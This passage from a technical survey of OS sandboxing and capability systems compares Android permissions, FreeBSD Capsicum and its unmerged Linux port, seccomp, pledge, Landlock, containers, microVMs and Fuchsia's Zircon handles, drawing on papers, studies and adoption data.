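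Checking an app's identity makes its permissions easy to change. Since Android 10, a user can allow an app to get the phone's location only while the app is in use, and Android 11 added one-time permissions. The system keeps granted permissions in one place, where services can look them up. Redell's forwarders could have achieved the same effect, but Android would have had to manage a forwarder for each combination of app and permission.

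Identity checks can also produce confused deputies. Suppose a map app has permission to use the phone's location and offers other apps a function that finds nearby restaurants. When another app calls that function, the location service receives only the map app's user ID, so the map app must check whether its caller should learn anything about the user's location. Android's designers expect such problems because they let apps define interfaces for other apps, and Mayrhofer and colleagues list the abuse of these interfaces among the threats to Android.

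### Delegation and ambient authority

These mechanisms work well when a process needs one particular thing from another. The keyboard gets access to one text field, and the renderer gets one file. Android tries to extend this to users' choices. When somebody shares a photo, they pick the receiving app and Android grants it access, but the grant covers only that photo. The Contacts Picker lets an app receive one contact instead of the whole address book. The user's choice both identifies the item and authorises its use, as a capability does, but the underlying mechanism is not always a capability. With Android's "URI permission grants", the system records which app may use a named item, which is closer to an access control list.

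Passing access freely also risks leaks. Mayrhofer and colleagues report that apps and system processes could expose files to one another by mistake when they communicated. SELinux, a part of the Linux kernel that enforces a system-wide policy, has restricted all programs outside the kernel since Android 5. The policy may therefore forbid an operation even when a process holds a valid reference.

Even with these mechanisms, ordinary apps still get ambient authority when they start. An Android app can ask the name server for many services, and Hackborn listed 20 basic ones in 2009, including telephony, audio and the clipboard. An app with the INTERNET permission can try to connect to any network address without receiving a reference to it. On a Mac, a program outside the sandbox can open many of the user's files by name. An attacker who takes over one of these programs can use all of this authority,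 even if its developers passed narrow references elsewhere.

Chrome's renderers on Android have little ambient authority because they run in isolated processes, which have no Android permissions and can reach only two Binder services. The browser process has to supply most of what a renderer needs, so passing a narrow reference limits what the renderer can do. Chrome's developers had to divide the browser into separate processes to achieve this. An app that runs in a single process gets no such protection, because all its code shares the same user ID and references.

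## Capsicum in FreeBSD and its Linux ports

Passing file descriptors to a program gives it access to particular files, but an ordinary Unix program can still open others by name. Capsicum lets a process give up that ability and keep only its descriptors. Robert Watson, Jonathan Anderson and colleagues at Cambridge and Google designed it for FreeBSD, which has included it since version 9.0. Google also tried to bring it to Linux, without success.

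### Capability mode and descriptor rights

A process enters capability mode by calling `cap_enter()`. After that, it cannot use global namespaces, which are sets of names shared across the machine, such as file paths, process numbers and network addresses. Calling `open()` on a path fails no matter who runs the program, but descriptors the process already holds keep working. The process cannot leave capability mode, and neither can any process it starts.

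The kernel also has to close less obvious routes. For example, programs use the `sysctl` call to read settings, some of which reveal other processes' network connections. Capability mode permits about 60 of more than 15,000 settings, according to FreeBSD's current *CAPSICUM(4)* manual page.

If a program cannot predict which files it will need, it can open a directory in advance and later call `openat()` with a name relative to that directory. The kernel rejects names that lead outside the directory. The original version of Capsicum rejected every name containing "..", even harmless ones. Watson and colleagues explain that two cooperating sandboxes could otherwise have rearranged the directories during a lookup and escaped.

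Capsicum also narrows what a descriptor allows. On ordinary Unix, a program can use a read-only descriptor to change the file's permissions. Capsicum divides operations into about 60 rights, and a process can remove rights from a descriptor but never add them. The rights belong to the descriptor, not to the open file, so a process can give another program read-only access to a file while keeping write access itself.

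capsicum-linux's *An Overview of Capsicum* (2015), a blog post from the Linux port, points out a drawback. A file opened through a directory descriptor inherits that descriptor's rights, so the directory descriptor must have every right that any of the files will need. To give each file narrower rights, a programmer needs a separate process that opens the files and passes on restricted descriptors.

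Unix programs normally control their child processes by process ID, which capability mode forbids. Capsicum's `pdfork()` call starts a child and returns a process descriptor for it. The parent can use the descriptor to wait for the child to finish, and closing the descriptor terminates the child.

Capsicum does not limit processor time or memory, which KeyKOS controlled through keys to meters and space banks. A hijacked program can still waste both. Holding a capability also does not override FreeBSD's ordinary permission checks.

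### Sandboxing tcpdump

The `tcpdump` program captures network packets and prints their contents. Its packet-parsing code has a history of vulnerabilities, and an attacker can reach that code by sending a malformed packet. Watson and colleagues sandboxed it as follows:

1. The program opens the packet-capture device and installs a filter for the packets the user wants. It does this with the user's ordinary authority.
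2. It restricts its standard input so that it can query the descriptor's status but not read from it. Otherwise, an attacker could read what the user types at the terminal. It restricts its two output descriptors to writing and a few related operations.
3. It calls `cap_enter()`.
4. It reads and prints packets in a loop, using only the descriptors it already holds.

Putting `tcpdump` into capability mode took two lines of code, including the error check, and restricting its descriptors took a few more. But the program could then no longer turn network addresses into host names. The standard library doesn't read the file that lists the name servers until the first lookup, and by then capability mode blocked the program from opening that file or connecting to a name server. Watson and colleagues replaced the library's lookup code with a version that sends requests to a local helper process.

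FreeBSD later provided a general solution called Casper, a set of helper services for sandboxed programs. Before entering capability mode, `tcpdump` opens a channel to Casper's name service. When it needs a host name, it sends the address through the channel, and the service, which has the authority to make the lookup, returns the result. This lets `tcpdump` show host names while sandboxed. According to the University of Cambridge Computer Laboratory's *Capsicum for FreeBSD*, `tcpdump` could at first use its sandbox only if the user turned off host names with the `-n` option.

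Each channel to a Casper service is a capability, but it can carry more authority than the program needs. An attacker who took over `tcpdump` could leak captured data by encoding it in the names it asked Casper to look up. Freeland's conference tutorial, *Sandbox Your Program Using FreeBSD's Capsicum* (2025), recommends limiting each channel. His example program restricts Casper's network service to looking up one host name on one port.

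### Six ways to sandbox Chromium

Chromium's developers confined its renderer processes differently on each operating system. Watson and colleagues added a Capsicum sandbox to the FreeBSD version and compared it with the five other Chromium sandboxes that existed in 2010.

| System and mechanism | Lines of code | Main weakness reported |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, access control lists | 22,350 | Left network connections and many USB sticks unprotected |
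| Linux, `chroot` | 605 | Restricted files but not the network, and needed a helper with root's power |
| Mac OS X, Seatbelt | 560 | Granted broad rights through a policy separate from the code |
| Linux, SELinux | 200 | Put all renderers under one policy, which let them read everything in `/etc` |
| Linux, early seccomp | 11,301 | Let renderers read any file, and relied on over 1,000 lines of handwritten assembly |
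| FreeBSD, Capsicum | 100 | Left no separate policy for tools to analyse |

The 100 lines that added the Capsicum sandbox to Chromium relied on earlier work. Chromium's developers had already divided the browser into separate processes, written the code for passing messages and arranged for renderers to receive fonts as descriptors. The FreeBSD version also reused shared-memory code from the Mac version. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that such a small change would have been impossible without this work.

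The line counts measure programming effort rather than protection. Capsicum's own designers identified the weaknesses, and they did not report attacking all six sandboxes under the same conditions. Their analysis still supports the narrower conclusion that mechanisms designed to separate users or enforce an administrator's policy were poorly suited to separating the parts of one user's program. The early version of seccomp in the table allowed little beyond reading, writing and exiting, so the result does not apply to the more flexible filters that Chromium now uses on Linux.

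### What the sandbox costs

Watson and colleagues measured Capsicum on a 1.86 GHz Intel server. Checking a descriptor's rights added about 0.06 microseconds to a system call, which was 10 per cent of the time to query a file's status and 4 per cent of the time to read 10,000 bytes. Entering capability mode took 1.2 microseconds. They found no measurable slowdown in `tcpdump`.

A sandbox in a new process takes longer. Creating one, exchanging a message with it and destroying it took about 1.5 milliseconds. The group split the compression program `gzip` into a part that opens files and a sandboxed part that compresses them, which added 2.4 milliseconds each time the program started. This mattered for tiny files, but from about 512 kilobytes the split and original versions' times were within 5 per cent of each other.

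Splitting `gzip` into two processes added 409 lines, about 16 per cent of its source code. The sandboxed version first appeared to run faster than the original because the programmers had forgotten to send the user's chosen compression level to the new process. The compiler could not detect this omission because the variable existed in both processes. Watson and colleagues called programmability the largest problem with Capsicum and similar approaches. Their measurements support that view, since the processor overhead was small for most uses.

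### Adoption in FreeBSD

FreeBSD 9.0 included Capsicum as an experimental feature that users had to compile into the kernel. FreeBSD 10.0 turned it on by default. Around the time of FreeBSD 10 and 11, the University of Cambridge Computer Laboratory listed 13 programs in the base system that used it, including the network configuration client `dhclient`, the tracing tool `kdump` and `uniq`, which removes repeated lines from text.

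Some of these programs use rights that ordinary Unix permissions could not easily express. One part of `auditdistd`, which collects security logs from other machines, can add records to a single directory but cannot change existing ones, so an attacker who took it over could not erase the evidence of an earlier break-in. `uefisign`, which signs boot software, examines files in a process that cannot access the private signing key.

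In other programs the protection is partial. `iscsid` and `ctld`, which connect computers to remote disks, use Capsicum only during login, because the kernel handles the connection after that.

Outside the base system, OpenSSH has used Capsicum on FreeBSD since version 6.5 to confine the process that checks users' credentials. Joris Giovannangeli adapted Capsicum for the related system DragonFlyBSD with support from Google's Summer of Code. The University of Cambridge Computer Laboratory's *Capsicum for DragonFlyBSD* describes parts of that version, especially process descriptors, as experimental.

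Capsicum has spread furthest among small system programs whose maintainers also work on FreeBSD. Many of these programs open a few files and then process data, which suits `cap_enter()`. Their maintainers work with capabilities directly, unlike most programmers on Apple's systems or the AS/400. But Capsicum gives users no protection in programs that nobody has converted to use it.

### Making conversion easier

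Anderson, Godfrey and Watson (2017), in *Towards oblivious sandboxing with Capsicum*, tried to confine programs without changing them. Their tool, `capsh`, opens a program, its libraries and the directories it will need, then enters capability mode and starts the program. The `libpreopen` library intercepts the program's calls to `open()`. If the requested path is inside one of the opened directories, the library replaces the call with an `openat()` on that directory's descriptor.

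The program can still use file names, but only inside the directories that `capsh` has given it. Anderson and colleagues suggest choosing those directories based on the user's command line or a file supplied with the program. Their prototype ran only simple programs whose needs `capsh` could list in advance.

Finding the forbidden operations in a program was tedious. In capability mode, the program often stopped at its first violation, so the programmer had to fix that one before discovering the next. In 2023 Jake Freeland extended FreeBSD's tracing tool, `ktrace`, to record violations while a program runs normally outside capability mode.

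FreeBSD's *Security Sandboxing Using ktrace(1)* traces `unzip` as an example. Most of the capability-mode violations in `unzip`'s own code came from looking up files relative to the current directory. The programmer could fix these by opening that directory before entering capability mode and using its descriptor afterwards. The trace also includes false alarms, such as system libraries opening files before the program would have entered capability mode.

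Freeland's 2025 tutorial covers a harder case, a program that relays messages to a device, sends signals to the processes that use it and writes to shared memory that they name. The program can open the device and its communication socket in advance, but not the shared memory. The programmer has to write a new Casper service for the signals and memory, with code to carry out each request and restrict what the program may ask for. OpenBSD's `pledge` needs only a list of broad permissions, but in Freeland's comparison none of them covers the shared memory.

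### The Linux ports

Meredydd Luff first ported Capsicum to Linux in 2012, as an intern at Google. David Drysdale, also at Google, took over the work and announced a newer version in October 2013, in a message that Laurie (2013) forwarded to a cryptography mailing list.

Drysdale sent a draft of Capsicum for Linux to the kernel developers in June 2014. Drysdale (2014) explains in *Adding FreeBSD's Capsicum security framework (part 1)* that the kernel had to check a descriptor's rights when it converted the descriptor number into an open file. If it checked earlier, another thread could substitute a different descriptor before the kernel used it. About 100 places in the kernel performed this conversion, and the draft changed 118 files.

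Corbet (2014), in *Capsicum for Linux*, predicted that the port's invasive changes would be hard to get accepted. The draft did not yet include `cap_enter()` or process descriptors, and Linux already had seccomp filters, which could in theory impose the same restrictions. Corbet nevertheless saw a practical benefit in reusing work that programmers had already done for FreeBSD.

Drysdale's second draft, in July, used seccomp filters to build capability mode. Eric Biederman, a Linux kernel developer, replied that file descriptors had been capabilities for more than 20 years and did not need another layer of rights. If Linux needed tighter limits, he wanted to attach them to the open file itself. That would have been simpler, but the limits would have applied to every process sharing the open file, so a process could not have passed on narrower access than it kept.

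Biederman also objected that Capsicum had no way to revoke access, a real gap that it shares with ordinary descriptor passing. For restricting access to files, he proposed mount namespaces, which can limit a process's view of the file system to chosen directories. Existing programs need fewer changes to use mount namespaces than to use Capsicum, but somebody has to set up and maintain the configuration separately from the program.

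Part of the argument was about O_BENEATH, a new flag that made `openat()` reject any path leading outside a given directory. Christoph Hellwig, another kernel developer, suggested confining lookups to the process's current directory instead. Luff replied that this would be too inflexible, and that the flag would be useful even without Capsicum. Chrome's developers were interested in it because seccomp filters cannot check paths but can check whether a call includes a particular flag. Drysdale submitted the flag separately.

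### What Linux adopted instead

Linux did adopt `execveat()`, which Drysdale wrote for the port and which starts a program from a descriptor. Other parts of the design arrived later in different forms. In *The inherent fragility of seccomp()*, a reader discussion on the news site LWN, wahern (2017) noted that Linux had still not accepted a patch needed for process descriptors, and thought the obstacle to Capsicum was more political than technical. In 2019 Linux introduced its own process descriptors, called pidfds, which prevent a program from signalling the wrong process after Linux reuses a process number. But a program can also obtain a pidfd by supplying a process number, so pidfds do not replace the global namespace of process numbers as Capsicum's process descriptors do in capability mode.

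LWN's *Restricting path name lookup with openat2()* traces another feature, `openat2()`, back to the 2014 `O_BENEATH` flag. Aleksa Sarai designed the call, which Linux added in 2020, to help programs handle paths that a hostile user might control. A program can use it to reject paths that lead outside a directory. This protects a correctly written program from a malicious path, but does not confine a program that an attacker has taken over, because the attacker can leave out the restriction. A seccomp filter cannot enforce the restriction either, because `openat2()` reads its options from a structure in the program's memory, which the filter cannot inspect. The call therefore does not provide what Luff wanted from `O_BENEATH`.

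Google eventually abandoned the port. According to ecosyste.ms' *Linux kernel with Capsicum support*, the project's code repository is archived and was last changed in June 2020. Linux's developers never formally rejected the port, because Drysdale had posted drafts for comment and the complete system never came up for a decision. Seccomp and namespaces had also made Capsicum less necessary, since Chromium could already use them to sandbox its renderers on Linux. That probably weakened Google's reason to keep maintaining a change that touched so much of the kernel.

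## Seccomp, pledge, Landlock, containers and virtual machines

Seccomp and namespaces, which made Capsicum less necessary on Linux, are among the tools that confine programs without giving them capabilities. A program confined this way still opens files by name and connects to network addresses with its user's authority, but the system refuses some of its requests. How much authority the program keeps depends on which requests the tool can tell apart.

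### How each tool works

Linux added seccomp in 2005. The original version allowed so little that very few applications could do meaningful work under it, as Anderson observed in *A comparison of Unix sandboxing techniques* (2017). The current version lets a program supply its own filter, which the kernel runs before every system call. The filter examines the call's number and arguments, then allows the call, returns an error or kills the program. Child processes inherit the filter.

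A seccomp filter can let a program write only to one descriptor, because a descriptor is a number. As Chromium's developers found, it cannot let the program open only one file, because the file's name is in the program's memory, which filters cannot read. Even if they could, another thread might change the name after the check. Anderson adds that a name can lead to a different file if somebody replaces a symbolic link during the lookup. Systrace, an earlier OpenBSD tool, checked names this way, and OpenBSD's developers removed it in 2016.

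OpenBSD's `pledge`, introduced the same year, groups system calls into "promises". A program that promises only "stdio rpath" may use files it has already opened and open others for reading. If it tries anything else, the kernel kills it and logs the violation. The program can give up promises later but cannot add any. A companion call, `unveil`, limits the program to listed paths, with separate permissions to read, write, execute and create. Both restrictions normally end when the process starts a different program, although it can now set promises for that program in advance.

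Landlock, which Linux added in version 5.13, controls access to files and network ports. According to the kernel's documentation, *Landlock* (Salaün 2026), a process lists the kinds of access it wants to control, which the kernel then denies by default, and adds exceptions for particular directories, files or ports. The process and any children it creates afterwards can add restrictions but never remove them. The kernel applies the rules to the file it actually finds, so Landlock avoids seccomp's problem with names.

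Landlock's developers have extended it gradually. Linux 6.7 added control over TCP connections, and 6.12 added control over signals (Landlock, 2025). The October 2026 documentation also covers UDP. Because developers cannot know which kernel their users have, Salaün recommends that programs apply whatever restrictions the kernel supports and skip the rest. The same program may therefore have more authority on an older kernel.

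Apple's Seatbelt applies a profile to a program, which is a list of rules about files, network access and other services. Salaün notes in *Landlock* (2024) that Seatbelt's rules identify files by patterns in their paths. A user can run an unmodified program under a profile with the `sandbox-exec` command, but DevSecFlops warns in *source code sandboxing* (2025) that Apple has deprecated the interface for developers. Apps from the Mac App Store also run in a sandbox. Anderson and colleagues point out that these apps must request the user's files through a trusted dialogue called a powerbox, where the user's choice grants access, as in Android's Contacts Picker.

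Containers combine several Linux features. Namespaces give a group of processes its own view of the file system, process numbers and network. Control groups limit processor time and memory, and a seccomp filter usually blocks the more dangerous system calls. A program in a container cannot open a file that is missing from its view, but it still uses the host's kernel, so a flaw in a permitted system call may let an attacker escape the container.

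gVisor, which Google released in 2018, puts another kernel between the program and Linux. This kernel runs as an ordinary process, handles most of the program's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host. A microVM, such as Amazon's Firecracker, uses the processor's virtualisation features to run a complete guest kernel with only a few simulated devices. Services that run code from strangers, or from language models, often use one of the two. Both leave an attacker with less of the host's kernel to attack. Salaün (2024) argues that virtual machines suit programs that share few resources with the host, because the host cannot tell why a guest is using the resources they do share.

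### One file and one host

Suppose a monitoring program has to read `/etc/monitor.conf` and contact one server on port 443. It rereads the file and reconnects every minute, so it must remain able to open files and make connections. The table covers the case where the developer or operator uses one tool and adds no separate firewall.

| Tool | What the developer changes | Who can apply it from outside | What the program can still do |
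|---|---|---|---|
| Seccomp | Adds a filter for system calls | Any program that starts it | Read any file its user can read, and contact any host |
| Pledge and unveil | Adds a few lines with the promises and the path | A program that starts it, by setting promises in advance | Read the one file, and contact any host |
| Landlock | Adds rules for the file and the port | Any program that starts it | Read the one file, and contact any host on port 443 |
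| Seatbelt | Nothing, if the user writes a profile | The user | Read the one file, and contact any host on port 443 |
| Container | Nothing | Whoever runs the container | Read the files in the container, and contact any host |
| gVisor or microVM | Nothing | Whoever runs it | The same as in a container, with less access to the host's kernel |

The entries for files make restrictions applied from outside look slightly better than they are. A program that starts under restrictions also needs permission to read its libraries, which a program that restricts itself can load beforehand.

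None of the tools limits the program to the one server. Seccomp cannot read the address the program wants to contact, for the same reason it cannot read file names. Landlock's network rules specify a port but not a host, and Seatbelt's can identify the local machine but not a particular remote one. An operator can add a firewall rule for a container or virtual machine, or make the program connect through a proxy that checks the server's name. A Capsicum program could instead hold a read-only descriptor for the file and a Casper channel limited to that server, but its developer would have to change the code that makes connections.

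The differences are smaller if the program needs to read the file only once and can keep one connection open. It can then open both, apply seccomp or `pledge`, and continue with access only to the descriptors it already has, as many Capsicum programs do.

### Seven developers write a filter

In *Playing in the Sandbox*, Alhindi and Hallett (2025) gave seven developers with seccomp experience an hour each to confine a similar program, written in 115 lines of C. The program repeatedly checked whether a port was open on one remote server, logged the result and renamed the log when it grew too large.

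Six developers produced working filters, all different, which allowed 9 to 27 system calls and took 19 to 298 lines of code. Two developers ran the monitoring program under `strace`, a tool that records system calls, and allowed everything it listed. That included 15 calls the program did not need after starting. One of these runs another program, so an attacker who took over the monitoring program could have started new processes.

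One of these two asked ChatGPT to write the filter. The first version allowed every system call by default, which the developer noticed and corrected. The program then failed when it tried to rename the log, because the original recording was too short to include a rename. This developer took longer than anyone else who finished.

Only one participant restricted the arguments of system calls, such as by allowing only TCP sockets. Some wanted to limit the paths the program could open, but seccomp cannot do this. Nobody rearranged the program to open its files and connection before restricting it. One developer had about half an hour left but considered the change too complicated.

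Alhindi and Hallett acknowledge that seven people are too few to show how common these mistakes are. But all seven had experience with seccomp, the program was very short, and every participant wanted to give it only the authority it needed. So the results are good evidence that seccomp can be hard to use well, even for people who understand its purpose.

It is also hard to find out why a program failed. A seccomp developer often has to write extra code to learn which system call the filter blocked. Linux 6.15 made this easier for Landlock by recording its refusals in the system's audit log. Openwall's *Landlock news #5* (2025) advised developers to test their programs on that version and correct their rules if any refusals appeared.

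### How many programs use these interfaces

In 2023 Alhindi and Hallett searched the source code of packages for four operating systems and counted those that called a sandboxing interface directly (*Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems*, 2024). They also checked which processes were using such an interface just after the computer started.

| System | Interface found | Packages calling it | Share of packages | Processes using it after startup |
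|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debian 11 | Seccomp | 406 | 0.68% | 5 of 120 |
| Fedora 37 | Seccomp | 396 | 0.62% | 16 of 137 |
| OpenBSD 7.3 | Pledge or unveil | 114 | 1.48% | 33 of 36 |
| FreeBSD 13.2 | Capsicum | 43 | 0.14% | 3 of 47 |

The search found Landlock only in test code and a sample program. Landlock was only two years old then, so current use may be much higher.

Far more packages depended on a sandboxed package, from 17 per cent on Debian to 45 per cent on FreeBSD. These figures are a poor measure of protection, because a program that uses a sandboxed SSH client for one minor task counts as dependent even if the rest of its code is unconfined.

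The direct counts include some duplicates and miss many sandboxed programs. Debian's 406 packages include 97 versions of Firefox. The counts omit programs in the OpenBSD and FreeBSD base systems, which account for much of the use of `pledge` and Capsicum. A container tool such as LXC counts as one package, although it can confine any number of programs. The study therefore measures how often application developers write sandboxing code, which is rare everywhere, rather than how many programs run in a sandbox.

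Alhindi and Hallett also found that about 80 per cent of the Linux packages using seccomp checked the arguments of system calls, but only one of the seven developers in their later study did. The packages included many copies of Firefox, which may explain part of the difference. Some developers used seccomp less precisely than it allows. For example, the developer of `xwallpaper`, a program that sets the desktop background, copied the list of 69 system calls that OpenBSD's "stdio" promise covers.

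### Why they spread

`pledge` requires less redesign than capabilities do. Supporters often say the same of all these tools, but the best direct comparison does not support the claim for seccomp. *Comparing sandboxing techniques* (Polo, 2021) describes confining the same small server on three systems. Alhindi and Hallett counted 549 lines of code for the server's seccomp sandbox, 96 for `pledge` and `unveil`, and 28 for Capsicum. Capsicum needed so few because the server already opened files relative to a directory.

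Polo had to split the server in two, because it also ran scripts that needed more authority, and both seccomp and Capsicum would have passed their restrictions on to the scripts. On OpenBSD he could confine both halves, because `pledge` lets a process start another program with fresh permissions. He thinks this is why OpenBSD can use `pledge` even in its command shell, which exists to start other programs. Anderson, who helped design Capsicum, considers the same behaviour `pledge`'s greatest weakness, since an attacker can escape from any process that has permission to start programs. Both are right, but the weakness does not affect a program like the monitor, which never needs that permission.

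Seccomp is probably more widely used than Capsicum because it is more available. Developers can call seccomp on almost any Linux machine, while Google's Linux port of Capsicum never became part of the kernel.

The ability to restrict a program from outside matters more for containers. It lets an operator confine a program whose developer never considered sandboxing. According to Anderson and colleagues, Capsicum offered no way to do this in 2017. Landlock's developers have been working on support in systemd, which starts services on most Linux systems, so that administrators can use Landlock to restrict programs from outside. Salaün (2024) objects that rules written separately from a program tend to be too broad, because the people writing them do not know what a particular run will need.

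*Locking Down Science Gateways with Landlock and Seccomp* (2025) recommends combining the two tools on websites that run scientific software for researchers, because an ordinary program can apply them to itself at any time, without an administrator. The highest coverage in the 2023 study, 33 of 36 processes on OpenBSD, also came from developers changing their own programs. OpenBSD's developers maintain both the kernel and those programs, an advantage most application developers lack.

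Containers, gVisor and microVMs are clearly better for compatibility with existing binaries. A company that has only the compiled version of a program cannot add a call to `pledge`. Sandboxing code inside a program can also make the program harder to port. *Mapping Linux capabilities(7) to our Capsicum rights(4)* (Gurney, 2020) includes an exchange in which a developer porting a Linux program to FreeBSD had temporarily left out its sandboxing code. The program's original developers insisted that he replace it, but he had almost no experience with FreeBSD's equivalents.

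Packaging gives people a reason to use a sandbox even if they do not care about security. Canonical's Snap format lets developers deliver one package to many versions of Linux, because each package contains the libraries it needs (Ruohonen and Ramadan, *Snaps*, 2025). The packages also run in sandboxes. Flatpak, a similar format for desktop programs, has the same two features. *Maratona Linux a tale of upgrading from Ubuntu 20.04 to 22.04* (2025) notes that Flatpak saves disk space by storing identical files only once.

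This plausibly explains much of the growth of containers, although neither paper measured why people chose these formats. These formats also have a security drawback. Ruohonen and Ramadan found that snaps were on average bloated and outdated, so a sandboxed program may contain old libraries with known flaws.

### Coarse grants and confused deputies

Supporters of capabilities object mainly that these tools grant authority in large blocks. Freeland calls the promises of `pledge` "privilege silos", because a program that needs one operation in a group gets them all. Anderson's example is "wpath", which lets a program open any file its user can write, even if the program needs to write only one private file. OpenBSD has since addressed that example with `unveil`, but has no equivalent for network addresses. In the monitoring example, an attacker who took over the program could still send the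 configuration file, with any passwords in it, to their own server.

The evidence for this objection is strong because it comes from the tools' documentation as well as from their critics. The seven developers' filters show that people also grant more than a tool requires. Capsicum reduces the problem but does not remove it, because a Casper channel without limits is also a broad grant.

The tools also do not eliminate confused deputies, because their restrictions apply to the whole program rather than to each request it carries out. Tymshare could have used `unveil` or Landlock to block its compiler from the billing file, but the statistics file would have remained exposed, just as it would with access control lists.

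Sandboxing can create a new kind of confused deputy. Some Unix programs run with their owner's privileges no matter who starts them. Salaün (2026) warns that such a program might misuse those privileges if it started under restrictions it did not expect. So before a process can restrict itself, Landlock normally requires it to give up the ability to gain privileges by starting such programs.

The argument about confused deputies is based on how the tools work, because neither of Alhindi and Hallett's studies counted attacks. A program that serves only one user and takes no file names from anyone else may never have the problem. The problem matters more for a server that acts for many clients, because a rule broad enough for all of them lets each client try to reach the others' files.

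## Fuchsia and its Zircon kernel

Fuchsia, an operating system that Google wrote from scratch, starts each program with almost no authority and adds what the program needs, whereas seccomp, Landlock and containers take authority away from programs that would otherwise have a great deal of it. Between 2021 and 2023, Google installed Fuchsia on all three models of its Nest Hub smart display. The company gave up plans to put it on smart speakers and stopped maintaining a version of Chrome for it.

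### Handles and rights

Zircon, Fuchsia's kernel, manages processes, memory, scheduling and messages. Like seL4, it leaves file systems, drivers and networking to programs outside the kernel. Programs refer to kernel objects by handles, which are 32-bit numbers. According to Fuchsia's *Zircon Kernel Concepts*, on the vast majority of system calls the kernel checks that a handle is in the calling process's table, refers to an object of the right type and carries the rights that the operation requires.

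Rights belong to the handle rather than the object, so two programs can have different rights over the same block of memory. A program that creates a block gets a handle with the rights to read it, write to it and pass the handle on, among others. It can let a second program read the block but not change it:

1. It duplicates its handle, leaving out the right to write. The kernel never gives a duplicate a right that the original lacks.
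2. It puts the duplicate in a message and writes the message to a channel, a two-way link to the second program. The kernel removes the duplicate from the sender's table.
3. When the second program reads the message, the kernel adds the handle to that program's table.

Unix lets a program keep a file descriptor that it passes to another process, but a Zircon program loses any handle it sends. To keep its access, the program has to duplicate the handle first, then send the duplicate and keep the original. Duplicating a handle requires a separate right, which the sender can remove when it sends the handle. The recipient can then pass the handle to another program only by giving it up.

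A few system calls, such as reading the clock, need no handle. Other calls create new objects, and the kernel controls these calls through the "job" that contains the calling process. A job is a group of processes with common resource limits. A program without a handle to a job cannot create another process.

Gonyeo, a Google engineer, explains Zircon in *Fuchsia Components and Linux Containers* by imagining a Unix process that could use only file descriptors. Fuchsia applies this rule to every program from the start, whereas Capsicum applies it only to programs that enter capability mode.

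### From a manifest to a running program

Nearly all software on Fuchsia runs as components, which form a tree. Each parent controls what its children can reach, and therefore which handles they receive. Each component has a manifest file that describes how to start it and lists the capabilities it needs or provides. These capabilities have names, and most represent a service that the component can contact over a channel.

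Gonyeo explains that, by default, a component has handles to its own process, its job and the directory containing its package. It has no network access or writable storage, and it cannot write to the system log or contact most other components. It also cannot start other processes, even with the handle to its job, apparently because the job's policy forbids this.

Suppose a developer writes a component that fetches weather forecasts. It needs the network but no storage, so its manifest could look like this:

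```
{
    program: {
        runner: "elf",
        binary: "bin/weather",
    },
    use: [
        { protocol: "fuchsia.posix.socket.Provider" },
        { protocol: "fuchsia.logger.LogSink" },
    ],
}
```

The runner is the part of the system that starts the program, here as ordinary compiled code in its own process. The `use` section lists two services the program needs, one for making network connections and one for the log. The program can use a listed service only if its parent also offers it. The parent may provide the service itself or pass it on from its own parent or another of its children.

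Gonyeo's diagrams show a component called `core`, which contains `network`, which in turn contains `netstack`, the program that handles connections. If the weather component is also a child of `core`, it gets access to the network as follows:

1. The manifest of `netstack` uses the keyword `expose` to make the socket service available to its parent, `network`.
2. The manifest of `network` exposes the service to `core`. This component has no program of its own and serves only to group the others and route their capabilities.
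3. The manifest of `core` uses the keyword `offer` to pass the service from `network` to the weather component.
4. A program called component manager builds the weather component's namespace, the set of names it can look up. The namespace includes the socket service but no storage directory.
5. The runner creates a job and a process, and starts the program with its namespace.
6. The program opens the socket service by name. Component manager follows the route back to `netstack` and connects the two programs by a channel, then plays no further part.
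7. The program asks `netstack` for a connection through that channel.

A Fuchsia component reaches services by name, but each name works only inside a namespace that the component's parent has approved. Another component could use the same name and reach a different service, such as a simulated network for testing. According to Google's Fuchsia release notes of July 2026, the system now usually passes the log connection to a component as a handle when it starts, which should shorten start-up.

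An attacker who took over the weather program could not save a file or start another program, but could contact any host, because the socket service covers the whole network. To limit the program to one weather server, a developer would have to write another component that makes the connection and offers a narrower service. The developer would have to decide what access that component should allow, but inserting it is easy in Fuchsia, because only the parent's manifest has to change if the component provides the same protocol.

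Google's tools check the fixed routes automatically when developers submit changes to Fuchsia. They generally cannot check components that the system adds while running, because the manifests do not list them in advance. Gonyeo notes that the set of components is mostly fixed when Google builds the operating system, which suits a consumer device with one purpose. seL4's main toolkits rely on a similar arrangement.

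### What the design left out

Fuchsia's *Original Principles*, which describes the system as of around April 2022, compares the designers' goals with what they built. They wanted no ambient authority, and they largely achieved this for components. The framework normally hides the identity of the component at the other end of a connection, so that a service cannot grant access based on who is calling. Android's Binder, by contrast, attaches the caller's user ID to each call.

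Fuchsia still uses identity in some places. Google's allowlists for sensitive capabilities identify components by their position in the tree. If a component also needs a route to the capability, the allowlist only narrows access and does not bring back ambient authority. "Environments" come closer to ambient authority, because children inherit these sets of runners and similar services unless a parent overrides them. The designers admit that this was a compromise between security and convenience.

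In an earlier version of the framework, a component called `sysmgr` created a group of programs with access to almost every system capability, so a program could very easily receive more capabilities than it needed. The later version requires an explicit route for each capability. A parent can still supply its children with a fake service, or even a modified runner that copies a child's private memory, so a component has to trust everything above it in the tree.

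The designers also planned to let components save their capabilities and recover them after a restart, but never built this, so a restarted component has to obtain its connections again. Fuchsia relies on the manifests to recreate the routes. KeyKOS avoided the problem by saving the state of the whole machine, including every key.

### The Nest Hub

In May 2021 Google began sending Fuchsia to owners of the first Nest Hub, a smart display it had released in 2018. InfoQ reported that Fuchsia replaced the Linux-based Cast OS and that Google expected no change in what the device could do. The update reached members of a preview programme first and other owners from August. The Nest Hub Max followed in August 2022, and by June 2023 Google was completing the change on the second-generation Nest Hub, according to 9to5Google (2023).

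Google had built the displays' interface with Flutter, a toolkit that also runs on Fuchsia, so it could keep the interface while replacing the operating system underneath. Android Central's *The Nest Hub (2nd Gen) is finally being updated to Fuchsia* quotes the company as saying there was "no impact on the user experience".

This is good evidence that a capability system can run a consumer product without making it noticeably worse. It is much weaker evidence of demand, because owners received Fuchsia in an automatic update and had no reason to prefer it. We also can't tell from an unchanged interface whether the displays became harder to attack.

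### Plans that Google reduced

Many observers expected Fuchsia to replace Android and ChromeOS, Google's system for laptops. Hiroshi Lockheimer, who ran both, had said in 2019 that Fuchsia was not meant to replace any existing system (Android Central, *Google's mysterious Fuchsia OS is finally going public*). But Google had tested Fuchsia on its Pixelbook laptop, and its developers were adapting the desktop version of Chrome for it.

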